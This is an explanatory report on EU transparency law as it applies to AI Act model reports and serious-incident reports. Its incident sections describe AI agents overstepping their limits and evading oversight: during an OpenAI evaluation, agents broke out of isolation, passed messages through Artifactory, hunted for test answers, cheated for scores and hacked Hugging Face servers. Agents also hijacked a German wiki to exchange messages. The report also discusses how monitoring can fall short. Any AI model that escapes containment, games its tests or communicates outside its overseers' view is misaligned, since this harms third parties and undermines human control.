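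When the Commission releases a document to an applicant under Regulation 1049/2001, the document becomes available to the public, and the Commission cannot refuse it to the next person who asks. The Commission therefore cannot use this regulation to give a report only to trusted researchers.

The European Commission released 28.5 percent of the documents requested in 2025 in full and 48.7 percent in part, and refused access to 22.8 percent, according to its report *On the application in 2025 of Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2026). Confirmatory applications led to wider access for about two thirds of the documents reviewed. These figures cover every policy area, so they probably overstate the chances of obtaining a company's risk assessment. The protection of investigations accounted for 8 percent of the exceptions used in first replies but 21.5 percent at the confirmatory stage, which suggests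 that disputes over investigation files are more likely than others to continue.

### The presumption for investigation files

Normally the Commission must examine each requested document and explain what specific harm its release would cause. For some files, the EU courts allow it to presume harm without examining the contents.

The leading case, *Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (2010), concerned a German glassmaker that wanted documents from the Commission's reviews of government subsidies. Under the rules for those reviews, the member state could see the file, but the company receiving the subsidy could not. The Court of Justice reasoned that a general right to read the documents would undermine this system, so the Commission could presume that disclosure would harm the purpose of its investigation.

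In *EnBW* (2014), the court applied similar reasoning to cartel investigations. EnBW, a German energy company, wanted the file on a cartel in electrical equipment because it was seeking compensation from the members. Competition law lets companies under investigation see the file so that they can defend themselves, but gives others no general right to see it. The court held that the Commission could presume that disclosure would harm both the investigation and the companies' commercial interests. An applicant can still show that the presumption doesn't cover a particular document, or that an overriding public interest justifies its release, but this is hard to do without having read the document.

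The courts have extended the presumption to merger reviews, infringement procedures against member states and ongoing anti-fraud investigations. EU Law Analysis (2025) describes the courts as very understanding of the Commission's wish to keep many of its non-legislative documents from the public.

The Commission wrote a longer list into its rules of procedure in December 2024. The list includes procedures under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, and "comparable administrative procedures". That phrase could easily cover enforcement of the AI Act, which the rules do not name. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* objects that the Commission cited no court authority for adding the two digital laws.

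Two legal challenges could overturn these rules. Emilio De Capitani, a former Parliament official, has challenged them because, in his view, they restrict the right of access to registered documents, according to Agence Europe. The Commission's definition also covers other files on its systems, so the court may have to decide how much the restriction matters. Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU Court of Justice* (2025) reports that the environmental group brought a second case in September 2025, objecting to the way the rules keep documents on ongoing cases from the public. Neither case appears to have produced a judgment by early December 2026.

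Even without the 2024 rules, the Commission would have a good argument for applying the presumption to formal proceedings under the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the Commission's procedural regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026. The regulation covers model evaluations and proceedings that may lead to fines, including access to the file and the protection of confidential information. According to its preamble, the right of access belongs to the provider that has received preliminary findings. Outsiders have no equivalent right, much as in a cartel case.

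The industry group CCIA Europe objected in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) that an earlier draft would give the Commission broad discretion over whether to redact information. It asked that third parties see the file only when they needed to, and that companies have more time to object to disclosure.

The argument is weaker for documents that arrive through routine supervision. Signatories send their Model Reports under the Code, whether or not the Commission suspects a breach. Mätzler reports that the AI Office's first formal requests to providers, in August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information". It is unclear whether replies to these requests already count as part of an investigation under the case law. If they do, almost everything the Office receives might count too.

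### The example of medicines

The Court of Justice has taken a different approach to data on medicines. *PTC Therapeutics* and *MSD Animal Health*, both decided in January 2020, concerned studies that companies had submitted to the European Medicines Agency to get their products approved. One was a clinical study of a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, and the others tested the toxicity of a veterinary medicine. The agency decided to release most of their contents, and the companies argued that it should have presumed the studies confidential in full.

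The court rejected this argument. It held that an institution may rely on a general presumption where one exists, but does not have to. The agency was free to examine the studies individually, and companies that wanted to keep passages secret had to explain specifically how disclosure would harm them, rather than cite a vague fear that competitors might benefit.

These rulings matter because a Model Report, like a drug study, is evidence about a product's safety that its developer submits for a public body to examine. The Commission may be entitled to presume that a Model Report is confidential if the report belongs to an investigation. But *PTC* and *MSD* suggest that it could choose to examine the report instead of relying on that presumption, which would make a blanket refusal partly a policy choice.

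The comparison has limits. EU medicines law has its own rules on publishing information about authorised products, while the AI Act does not require approval before a model goes on sale or publication of the risk assessment. Companies can also win cases about medicines, as in a dispute over BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine, where the General Court allowed the agency to withhold technical data to protect commercial interests. Chambers' *Technical vaccine data does not have to be disclosed on request* calls this a rare victory for a company and notes that an appeal is pending.

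### The dispute over X's risk assessment

The closest precedent for how the Commission would treat a Model Report is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large online platforms to assess systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights every year. Platforms must send a report of each assessment to the Commission and later publish it, although they can remove confidential information from the published version.

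X sent its first DSA risk assessment report on 14 September 2023. Twelve days later Fanta, a journalist at the news organisation Follow the Money, asked the Commission for a copy in a request titled *X's DSA risk assessment*. The Commission refused in November to protect X's commercial interests, and the next day he asked it to reconsider. In December the Commission opened a formal investigation of X, based partly on the report. When it confirmed its refusal in June 2024, it added the investigation as a reason and relied on a general presumption of non-disclosure.

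The request came before the investigation, but the Commission took more than seven months to decide on the confirmatory application and could then rely on events in between. This would be worrying for anyone requesting a Model Report, because a slow reply can strengthen the grounds for refusal.

Fanta complained to the European Ombudsman in September 2024. In a preliminary view two months later, the Ombudsman pointed out that the courts had not established a presumption for DSA investigations, as the Commission had acknowledged. The Commission could at best argue by analogy with competition cases. X published a redacted version of the report the same month, on the last day allowed, but Fanta objected that X had removed key parts.

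The European Commission mainly argued that a risk assessment becomes part of its case file on arrival. In a reply of March 2025, it maintained that the presumption against disclosure covers any document in the file of a specific investigation. It also argued that the DSA gives only the parties concerned access to the file and requires professional secrecy. It said companies would lose trust and become less willing to cooperate if the public could obtain reports early.

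The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, from November 2025, rejected the comparison with competition files. The rules in those earlier cases were meant to protect professional secrecy, whereas the DSA requires platforms to publish their risk assessments, even during an investigation, so these documents cannot reasonably be secret in full. The Ombudsman asked the Commission to examine the report individually and grant as much access as possible, including to passages X had removed.

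The European Commission refused to release the report before its publication date. It argued that early release would bypass the DSA's own system and deprive platforms of their right to remove confidential information. It also argued that if X did not reply when consulted, the Commission would have to decide for itself which passages were sensitive, and X might sue. The Commission considered the interest in checking X's compliance, or in understanding the risks of using its service, to be private even if many people shared it. The Commission had not contested any of X's redactions.

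The last of these arguments is especially hard to accept. The Commission supervises systemic risks because they affect society, so it seems odd to treat an interest in understanding them as merely personal. The Commission's concern about having to judge sensitive passages is also weak, since Regulation 1049/2001 expressly gives it that task. Its concern about timing is more reasonable. If the legislator has set a deadline for publishing a redacted version, early release could give competitors information that the platform was still entitled to remove.

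On 7 May 2026 the European Ombudsman closed the case with a finding of maladministration in *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026). The Ombudsman noted that if a company's possible silence justified a refusal, no document written by an outside party could become public. The Ombudsman also doubted that disclosure would damage cooperation, because platforms must provide information by law and risk fines if they do not. The decision cited the rapid development of AI tools as one reason the public interest in timely information about platforms' risks was growing.

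The finding did not oblige the Commission to release anything. More than two and a half years after his request, Fanta had access only to the version that X had redacted. He could have sued instead of complaining to the Ombudsman, and a court might have settled whether the presumption applies. The Commission and the Ombudsman disagree on that question. *Batchelor* did not resolve it, because the General Court upheld the refusal under the exception for court proceedings and did not need to decide whether a presumption protected the Commission's investigation.

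A request for a Model Report would be harder to win. The Ombudsman's main argument was that platforms must publish their risk assessments, but the AI Act contains no such duty for providers. The Code calls for signatories to publish summaries in some cases, which is a weaker basis for expecting disclosure. The Commission could also argue more strongly that disclosure would damage trust, since some providers might leave the voluntary Code if they expected their reports to become public.

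Other parts of the Ombudsman's reasoning would still apply. The Commission would have to explain why the whole report was sensitive, not just the passages on training methods or dangerous capabilities. It could consult the provider about the rest. The argument that people need to understand systemic risks is at least as strong for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon as for a social media platform.

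### Requests so far, and questions from Parliament

No request for a Model Report or an incident report had become public by early December 2026. Some may have been made, since requests through the Commission's own portal may not appear elsewhere. A request from the first week of enforcement might also still be awaiting a final answer, judging by how long the Commission took with X's report. The Commission's rules provide for publishing anonymised confirmatory decisions, so an eventual refusal could show how it applies the presumption to the AI Act.

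Public requests on related subjects have been less ambitious. Carvalho asked the AI Office which civil society groups helped draft the Code and what they contributed. Another applicant asked the Commission for documents on how large platforms consult outsiders about systemic risks under the DSA, in an AsktheEU request titled *Stakeholder engagement practices of VLOP/SEs for systemic risk management*. The site lists that request as waiting for an internal review.

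On 8 October 2026 the European Ombudsman closed an inquiry into the energy consumption of general-purpose models and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's objectives for energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). Energy use is probably easier to disclose than dangerous capabilities, because publishing the figures creates little risk of misuse, though companies may still regard them as commercially sensitive.

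Members of the European Parliament can also put questions to the Commission, which must reply under Article 230 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. For some information, this could work better than a request for documents. A member could ask how many serious incidents providers had reported since August 2026, and the Commission could not refuse just because no existing document contained the total. It could still withhold confidential details, but the total alone would usually not reveal any.

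## What becomes public from model reports and risk assessments

Signatories of the Code of Practice give the AI Office their full Frameworks and Model Reports. The public gets only summaries, which the providers write and publish themselves, and the Code does not always require them. OpenAI has published a summary of its Framework, but its list of EU documents includes no summary of a Model Report. Anthropic has published a long risk report under its own policy. After reading the confidential version, outside reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

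### From the Framework to the Model Report

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* as independent experts appointed by the Commission. Suppose a signatory has notified the Commission that a model it is training will cross the computation threshold. Under the chapter, it must complete the internal approval of its Framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

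The Framework describes how the signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, usually by defining tiers of dangerous capability, and what safeguards each tier requires. It must also estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier that the signatory's models have reached so far, and the signatory may use forecasts pooled with other providers to make this estimate. At least once a year, the signatory must check whether the Framework is still adequate and whether it has been following the Framework. The signatory must record any breaches and the reasons for them, but the Code expressly requires it to send the Office only the Framework and its updates. The Office may therefore have to ask for the record of breaches.

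Before release, the signatory carries out a full risk assessment. It identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. Every assessment must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The results go into the Model Report.

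| Part of the Model Report | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Model description | Outline of the architecture, training and capabilities; expected uses; versions; intended behaviour, including the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user writes anything) |
| Reasons for proceeding | Why the remaining risk is acceptable, with what safety margin, what would undermine that conclusion, and how the company made the decision |
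| Risk analysis | Estimates of each risk, the assumptions behind them, and a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model's capabilities fully drawn out |
| Evaluation results | All results relevant to the risks, the methods and scoring, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
| Safeguards | All safety and security measures, the limits of the safety measures, and the kinds of attacker that the security measures should stop |
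| Plans | How the company intends to develop the model over the next six months |
| External reports | Available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, or the reasons for using no outside evaluator |
| Changes in the risk landscape | Developments that affect how companies should manage risk, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow |

The random samples are particularly useful to a regulator. A low score on a biology test might mean that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, or only that it refused to answer or misunderstood the format. The Office can use the samples to judge which is more likely, and it can ask for more of them.

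The signatory must send the report to the Office by the time the model goes on the market, and may redact it only if national security laws require this. If the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can deliver the report up to 15 business days late, but must promptly send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any changes in the risk landscape. The Office might therefore receive the evaluation results three weeks after customers start using the model. By then, the signatory may already have published a system card, a technical document that developers often release with a new model.

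A signatory must update the report if it has reason to think its grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold, for example after a serious incident or a large gain in capability. If the company plans a model change that requires an update, it must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. This rule exempts a model that has not changed, that the company will surpass within a month, or that is similarly safe to an earlier model. The Office receives each update within five business days of its approval.

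The chairs who led the drafting expected these reports to give the Office "unique information", according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They urged the Office to use this information in international discussions while respecting trade secrets. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, few enough for one team to compare their reports.

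### When a signatory must publish a summary

Measure 10.2 of the Code requires signatories to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A signatory may not have to publish anything, and a required summary need only include the parts that serve this purpose. Other reasons for publishing, such as helping citizens judge how well the Office does its job, are not enough on their own.

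Measure 10.2 does not specify who decides what is necessary. In practice, the signatory decides first, and the Office can object when it monitors compliance with the Code. The measure would have almost no effect if a company could treat publication as unnecessary because it had already assessed the risks itself and the Office had the full report, since signatories send the Office full reports in every case. Publication also lets other people contribute. Researchers may find a flaw in an evaluation that the provider missed, and a company that builds products on the model may need to know the limits of its safeguards before adding its own.

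Even if a summary is necessary, it can be short. A summary of a Model Report must include "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but it can leave out the sample outputs, the external evaluators' reports and the full reasons for releasing the model.

The signatory can also remove material to keep its safeguards effective and "to protect sensitive commercial information". The Code does not define that phrase, which could cover more than trade secrets. Measure 10.2 does not require the signatory to mark the removals, explain them or state whether they affect the conclusions. It also sets no deadline for publication, so a summary could appear months after the model is released.

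A signatory need not publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and be unaware of any other difference that would materially increase the risk. A small, cheap version of a flagship model could qualify, but the next flagship usually could not. The exemption applies to a Framework only if all the signatory's models qualify.

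The reference model must either have completed a full risk assessment, with the Office having received its Model Report, or have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025. A provider could therefore skip the summary for a new model by comparing it with an old one that never had a Model Report. The provider would need to know the old model well and have no reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable. This option matters less as models improve, because fewer new ones score as low as those from early 2025. The Office would still receive the provider's justification, but Measure 10.2 does not require the provider to tell the public that it is using the exemption.

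The public may learn more from outside testers. The Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. This does not apply if a model is similarly safe to a reference model. Signatories must not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings and follow certain rules. Other than in exceptional cases, signatories can delay or block publication for at most 30 business days. Evaluators can test a provider's public claims against the model's behaviour, but their access does not include the Model Report.

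### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the publicly available summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code. It also serves as OpenAI's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires large developers to publish one, so OpenAI would probably have published something similar without the Code. OpenAI said in its announcement that the document applies parts of its older Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties.

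| What the Code requires in a Framework | What OpenAI's public summary contains |
|---|---|
| Points that trigger lighter evaluations, with reasons | Two examples: an updated model, or reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed |
| Criteria for acceptable risk, including tiers | Three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation |
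| Safeguards required at each tier | General descriptions of safeguards, not linked to particular tiers |
| Estimates of when models will pass the highest tier reached so far | None |
| How outside actors, including governments, influence decisions to proceed | A statement that OpenAI may consult experts, but no process for governments |
| Who is responsible for managing risk | The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees it for the EU; the Preparedness Framework gives further details |
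| How the company updates the Framework | An annual assessment, and a published log of material changes within 30 days |

The full Framework may include material that is missing from the summary, because the Code allows removals. For example, the copy that the AI Office received may contain the missing forecasts.

OpenAI's lack of tiers for manipulation is more revealing. The Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each of the four risks they must all assess, and to estimate the probability and severity of harm. OpenAI writes that it makes such estimates for the other three risks but is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation. It considers monitoring after release a better way to address many of these risks than testing beforehand. That may be reasonable, but readers can see without any confidential material that it is hard to reconcile with what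 OpenAI committed to when it signed the Code.

The section on updates contains a similar discrepancy. The Code requires an updated Model Report for the most capable models every six months unless an exception applies. OpenAI promises only to "determine whether to update" the report every six months. It would also skip an update if the model's capabilities had not *materially* changed, while the Code's exception applies only if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools have not changed at all. The difference may be minor in practice, but it gives OpenAI more discretion than the Code.

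The summary describes risk tiers but does not assign any model to one, so it does not show how risky any particular model is. It explains, for example, that a model in the highest tier for cyber offence could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

OpenAI records its risk assessments in Model Reports and publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other documents when a model launches. Its help page, *EU AI Act*, lists the governance framework, system cards and summaries of training data, but no Model Report summaries. OpenAI presents the system cards as general safety information. They could still satisfy Measure 10.2, which does not require a particular title or format, but readers cannot tell which parts of the Model Report OpenAI has left out.

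### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a different kind of document, published on 14 August under the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy. Its title and introductory headings do not mention the Code. It covers several models for the period up to 15 July, whereas a Model Report normally covers one model at its release. It is also much longer than a summary needs to be, at 186 pages according to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

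| What the Code requires in a Model Report | What Anthropic's public Risk Report covers |
|---|---|
| Model description | The models in scope, including Mythos 5 and one called only "Model 2", and the possible effects of their training |
| Reasons for accepting the risk | For misalignment, an argument built from eight numbered claims, followed by an overall assessment |
| The four required risks | Misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons; cyber offence and manipulation are not among its three main threat models |
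| Evaluation results | An alignment assessment and tests of the company's monitoring, among others |
| Safeguards and their limits | Monitoring of internal use, protection of model weights, isolated test environments and code reviews, with a section on limitations |
| External reports | Reviews that the evaluator METR published separately |

Anthropic's report covers misalignment in more depth than the Code requires of a public summary. However, its main threat models cover fewer kinds of risk than the Code lists, so it would not fully replace a Model Report summary. Anthropic may discuss cyberattacks and manipulation elsewhere, but a reader would have to combine several documents to cover them all.

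The report also contains information that few companies would want to publish. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one example: the filters were missing from exchanges with contractors for eleven months. Anthropic also gave itself a worse safety verdict than it had in February. A Code summary could have left out the missing filters, since it only has to describe safeguards at a high level.

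### What redactions can hide

The AI Office can compare a signatory's public documents with the full report, but it does not have to publish the comparison. OpenAI's governance framework lists feedback from the Commission as a possible input to its risk assessments but does not describe any such feedback. The closest substitute for a published comparison is the work of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and has read confidential versions of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

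In October 2026, METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their assessment solely on the internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophe low, but more because its models had limited capabilities than because of its safeguards and alignment training. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

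Anthropic's public report had a section on the limitations of monitoring, but it lacked the examples that would have shown readers how serious those limitations were. Readers could agree with METR that the risk was low while trusting one of the safeguards too much. That mistake would matter more as models became more capable, because METR did not expect the safeguards alone to keep the risk low.

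Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept its conclusions. The public therefore learned that the monitoring might be weaker than it looked, but did not learn what the examples were. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight.

Redactions also made Anthropic's public estimate of how much AI speeds up its research look more certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out the possibility of a higher figure.

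METR published two documents about AI R&D at Anthropic on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could still publish its main conclusions. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on it, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers of a Code summary have no right to any of this information.

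Redacted information is not always important to a report's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Except where it noted otherwise, METR found that none of the companies' redacted information was important to its conclusions.

A full report can also be unconvincing. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, even though METR had access to additional non-public material.

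None of these documents is a Model Report. Anthropic chose to let outsiders read its confidential material, and a company with more to hide might not have, so METR's findings may not be typical of the industry.

### The reasons for redaction

Security is a strong reason to redact a passage that would help someone get around a safeguard, such as one describing the kinds of activity a monitoring system tends to miss. Even the provider's own staff could use such details to avoid detection.

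The same reason is weaker for general statements about how well a safeguard works. Anthropic could disclose that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months without explaining how to make a weapon. It could probably also have disclosed how many serious cases its monitoring had missed while withholding the details. A provider may want to fix a weakness before disclosing it, but this would justify only a delay in disclosure.

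Anthropic said its redactions to METR's November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is commercial, since the redactions protect Anthropic's lead over those developers. It is also partly about safety, since helping competitors build more capable models faster could increase the risks that these reports cover. Outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more.

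The commercial reason for withholding a passage is generally stronger if the passage explains how to do something than if it only reports how well it worked. A new method for speeding up research could be valuable to a competitor. The statement that the speed-up might exceed a factor of two is much less useful, especially as Anthropic had already said publicly that its estimate was below two. The distinction is imperfect, because even a figure alone can encourage rivals to invest in an approach, but it would still justify publishing more of the uncertainty in risk estimates than Anthropic did.

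Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a broader argument against relying on confidential review. She points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and argues that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. In a mature field, an inspector can check a confidential document against an accepted test. For loss of control, the AI Office often has to judge whether the test is good, and so do the providers, who have promised in the Code to use at least state-of-the-art evaluations. The Code encourages providers to share evaluation methods with one another, which would help, but outside researchers cannot find mistakes in methods they never see.

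## What becomes public from serious-incident reports

Very little of what providers tell the AI Office about serious incidents has become public. By early December 2026, the Commission had confirmed receiving one incident report, about OpenAI agents that took over an abandoned German wiki. It had not disclosed when the report arrived or what it contained. The public has learned far more about that incident, and about a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, from OpenAI, Hugging Face, outside researchers and journalists than from the Commission.

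### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, the provider of a systemic-risk model must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.

An event is a serious incident only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms in the Act's definition, such as a death or serious damage to property. The definition covers any "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025), so the system does not have to be faulty. If criminals used a chatbot to shut down a power grid, that could qualify even if the chatbot was working as designed.

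*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* calls it odd that a risk-based law defines a serious incident only by harm that has already occurred, since risk normally includes harm that might happen. Under this definition, a provider that caught a model trying to break out of a test would not have to report it.

Some US state laws go slightly further than the EU definition. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which share a definition with four categories of incident. Three of the categories require actual harm. The fourth, which the EU definition lacks, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

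### Deadlines and follow-up reports

The Act does not define "without undue delay" in days, but the Code of Practice does for signatories. act legal lists the deadlines for the first report.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 5 days |
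| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The Code counts these deadlines from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. For deaths and infrastructure failures, a reasonable suspicion that the model was a cause is enough. A signatory has more time to report a death than a cyberattack, so the deadlines seem to reflect how quickly the authorities might need to act to stop the damage from spreading, not just how severe the harm is.

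The five-day category is broader than the Act's definition, which does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A hack that causes no serious harm to property could therefore fall under the Code but not clearly under the Act. A provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, must follow only the general standard, although the Commission could use the Code's deadlines to judge what is reasonable.

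After the first report, the signatory must send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The final report is due within 60 days of resolving it. The signatory may group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest one, so there could be fewer reports than incidents. It must keep its records for at least five years.

### The Commission's template

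The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. The first report must give the start and end dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It must also describe the provider's response and recommend what the authorities should do. Later reports add a root cause analysis, with the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. They also cover related patterns the provider has noticed since the model's release, including near misses.

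The disclosure of near misses partly makes up for the narrow definition of a serious incident. A provider does not have to report a near miss on its own, but after a serious incident it must disclose earlier near misses that were probably connected to it. The Office could then learn that the provider had warning signs before the incident.

Providers need only report what they know, but they must record what information is missing. The Commission wants them to start collecting evidence before anything goes wrong, because logs and other records are easily lost or overwritten.

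act legal compares the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing to the EU's rules on personal data breaches, under which a report does not automatically lead to a penalty. It adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice. A report could still give the Commission grounds to investigate.

act legal's summary of the template mentions neither a promise of confidentiality nor any plan to publish reports. Providers do not need such a promise, since Article 78 already covers their reports. But a provider also cannot tell from that summary whether the Commission might one day publish the date of an incident or a lesson drawn from it.

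### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well several models could hack. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and tried to keep the models off the internet. They could install software only through Artifactory, a program that fetched approved packages.

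OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how this isolation failed. AI agents running on the models exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, and used Artifactory as a message board to share discoveries. Some that were stuck on exercises looked for the answers elsewhere. They found Hugging Face passwords that users had exposed online, then used further security flaws to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. According to Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, and much of the activity took place within 13 hours.

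| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but the company did not know which model was behind it |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The unreleased model was a research prototype that it had never meant to release; the models had also accessed four accounts on four other services |
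| 31 July | Commission officials | OpenAI had told the Commission about the incident before making it public |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff | A 40-minute reconstruction of the breach at the Black Hat security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI | A full technical report, including warning signs from late May |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation | The results of their separate investigation of the models' behaviour |
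| 14 October | Euronews | The AI Office had sent OpenAI a formal request for information about the incident |
| 4 December | Bloomberg | The Commission was preparing a formal investigation |

Hugging Face disclosed the breach first. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not identify the model from them. OpenAI connected its models to the breach on 20 July and announced this the next day.

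The Commission probably learned of OpenAI's involvement at almost the same time. In Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, an official said that both companies had privately informed the Commission before the incidents became public. If so, OpenAI told the Commission within about a day of making the link, well inside the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. But the official did not call this an incident report, and said the Commission would consider whether to follow up "more formally". The public therefore does not know whether OpenAI treated the breach as reportable under Article 55.

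OpenAI's first account left out important earlier warning signs. In July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. A month later, readers learned that another internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. Constantin reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company had failed to act on several such signs.

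The template requires later reports to include information like these warnings. If OpenAI did file a first report by 25 July, its first update would have been due by 22 August, and the AI Office might have read about the missed warnings a few days before the public did. If OpenAI had chosen not to publish its technical report, the Office and investigators whom the company let in might have been the only outsiders to know about the warnings.

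By late August, most of the information that the template covers was public, including the dates, damage, models and probable causes. OpenAI identified four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: cheating to get a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. It also published extracts from the agents' written reasoning. That is much more than anyone could expect from a regulator's summary, but OpenAI decided what to include.

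The Commission has said much less about its own view of the breach. After Bloomberg's report in December, a spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### The German wiki

In the second case, OpenAI agents took over an abandoned German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the agents occupied it for two months in the spring of 2026 and wrote about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. They stole nothing, and no one has shown that they caused measurable harm.

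| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| Around late August | Outside researchers | OpenAI agents had occupied the wiki |
| 5 September | OpenAI | It confirmed the incident, called it a case of misalignment and promised a framework for disclosing such events within weeks |
| Early September | Reuters | OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before the company commented |
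| By 8 September | The Commission | OpenAI had submitted an incident report |
| 11 September | The Commission | It was in close contact with OpenAI and could, in extreme cases, order a provider to withdraw or recall a model |

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed the report but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. He said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and that providers had to be precise about the measures they planned to take. At the 11 September press briefing, he added that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", according to Cornelißen.

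Whether a provider reported an incident "without undue delay" depends on how long it took to report after becoming aware of it. The public knows from Reuters that OpenAI's leaders were aware of the wiki incident weeks before 5 September. Without the date of the report, nobody outside OpenAI and the Commission can judge whether it was late.

If OpenAI reported the incident soon after its leaders found out, the reporting system worked and the Office knew about the wiki before the public did. One could then ask why the Commission had not warned other website owners. If OpenAI reported it only after the researchers published their findings, the legal duty gave the Office no early warning, and the Office could have learned the basic facts from the news.

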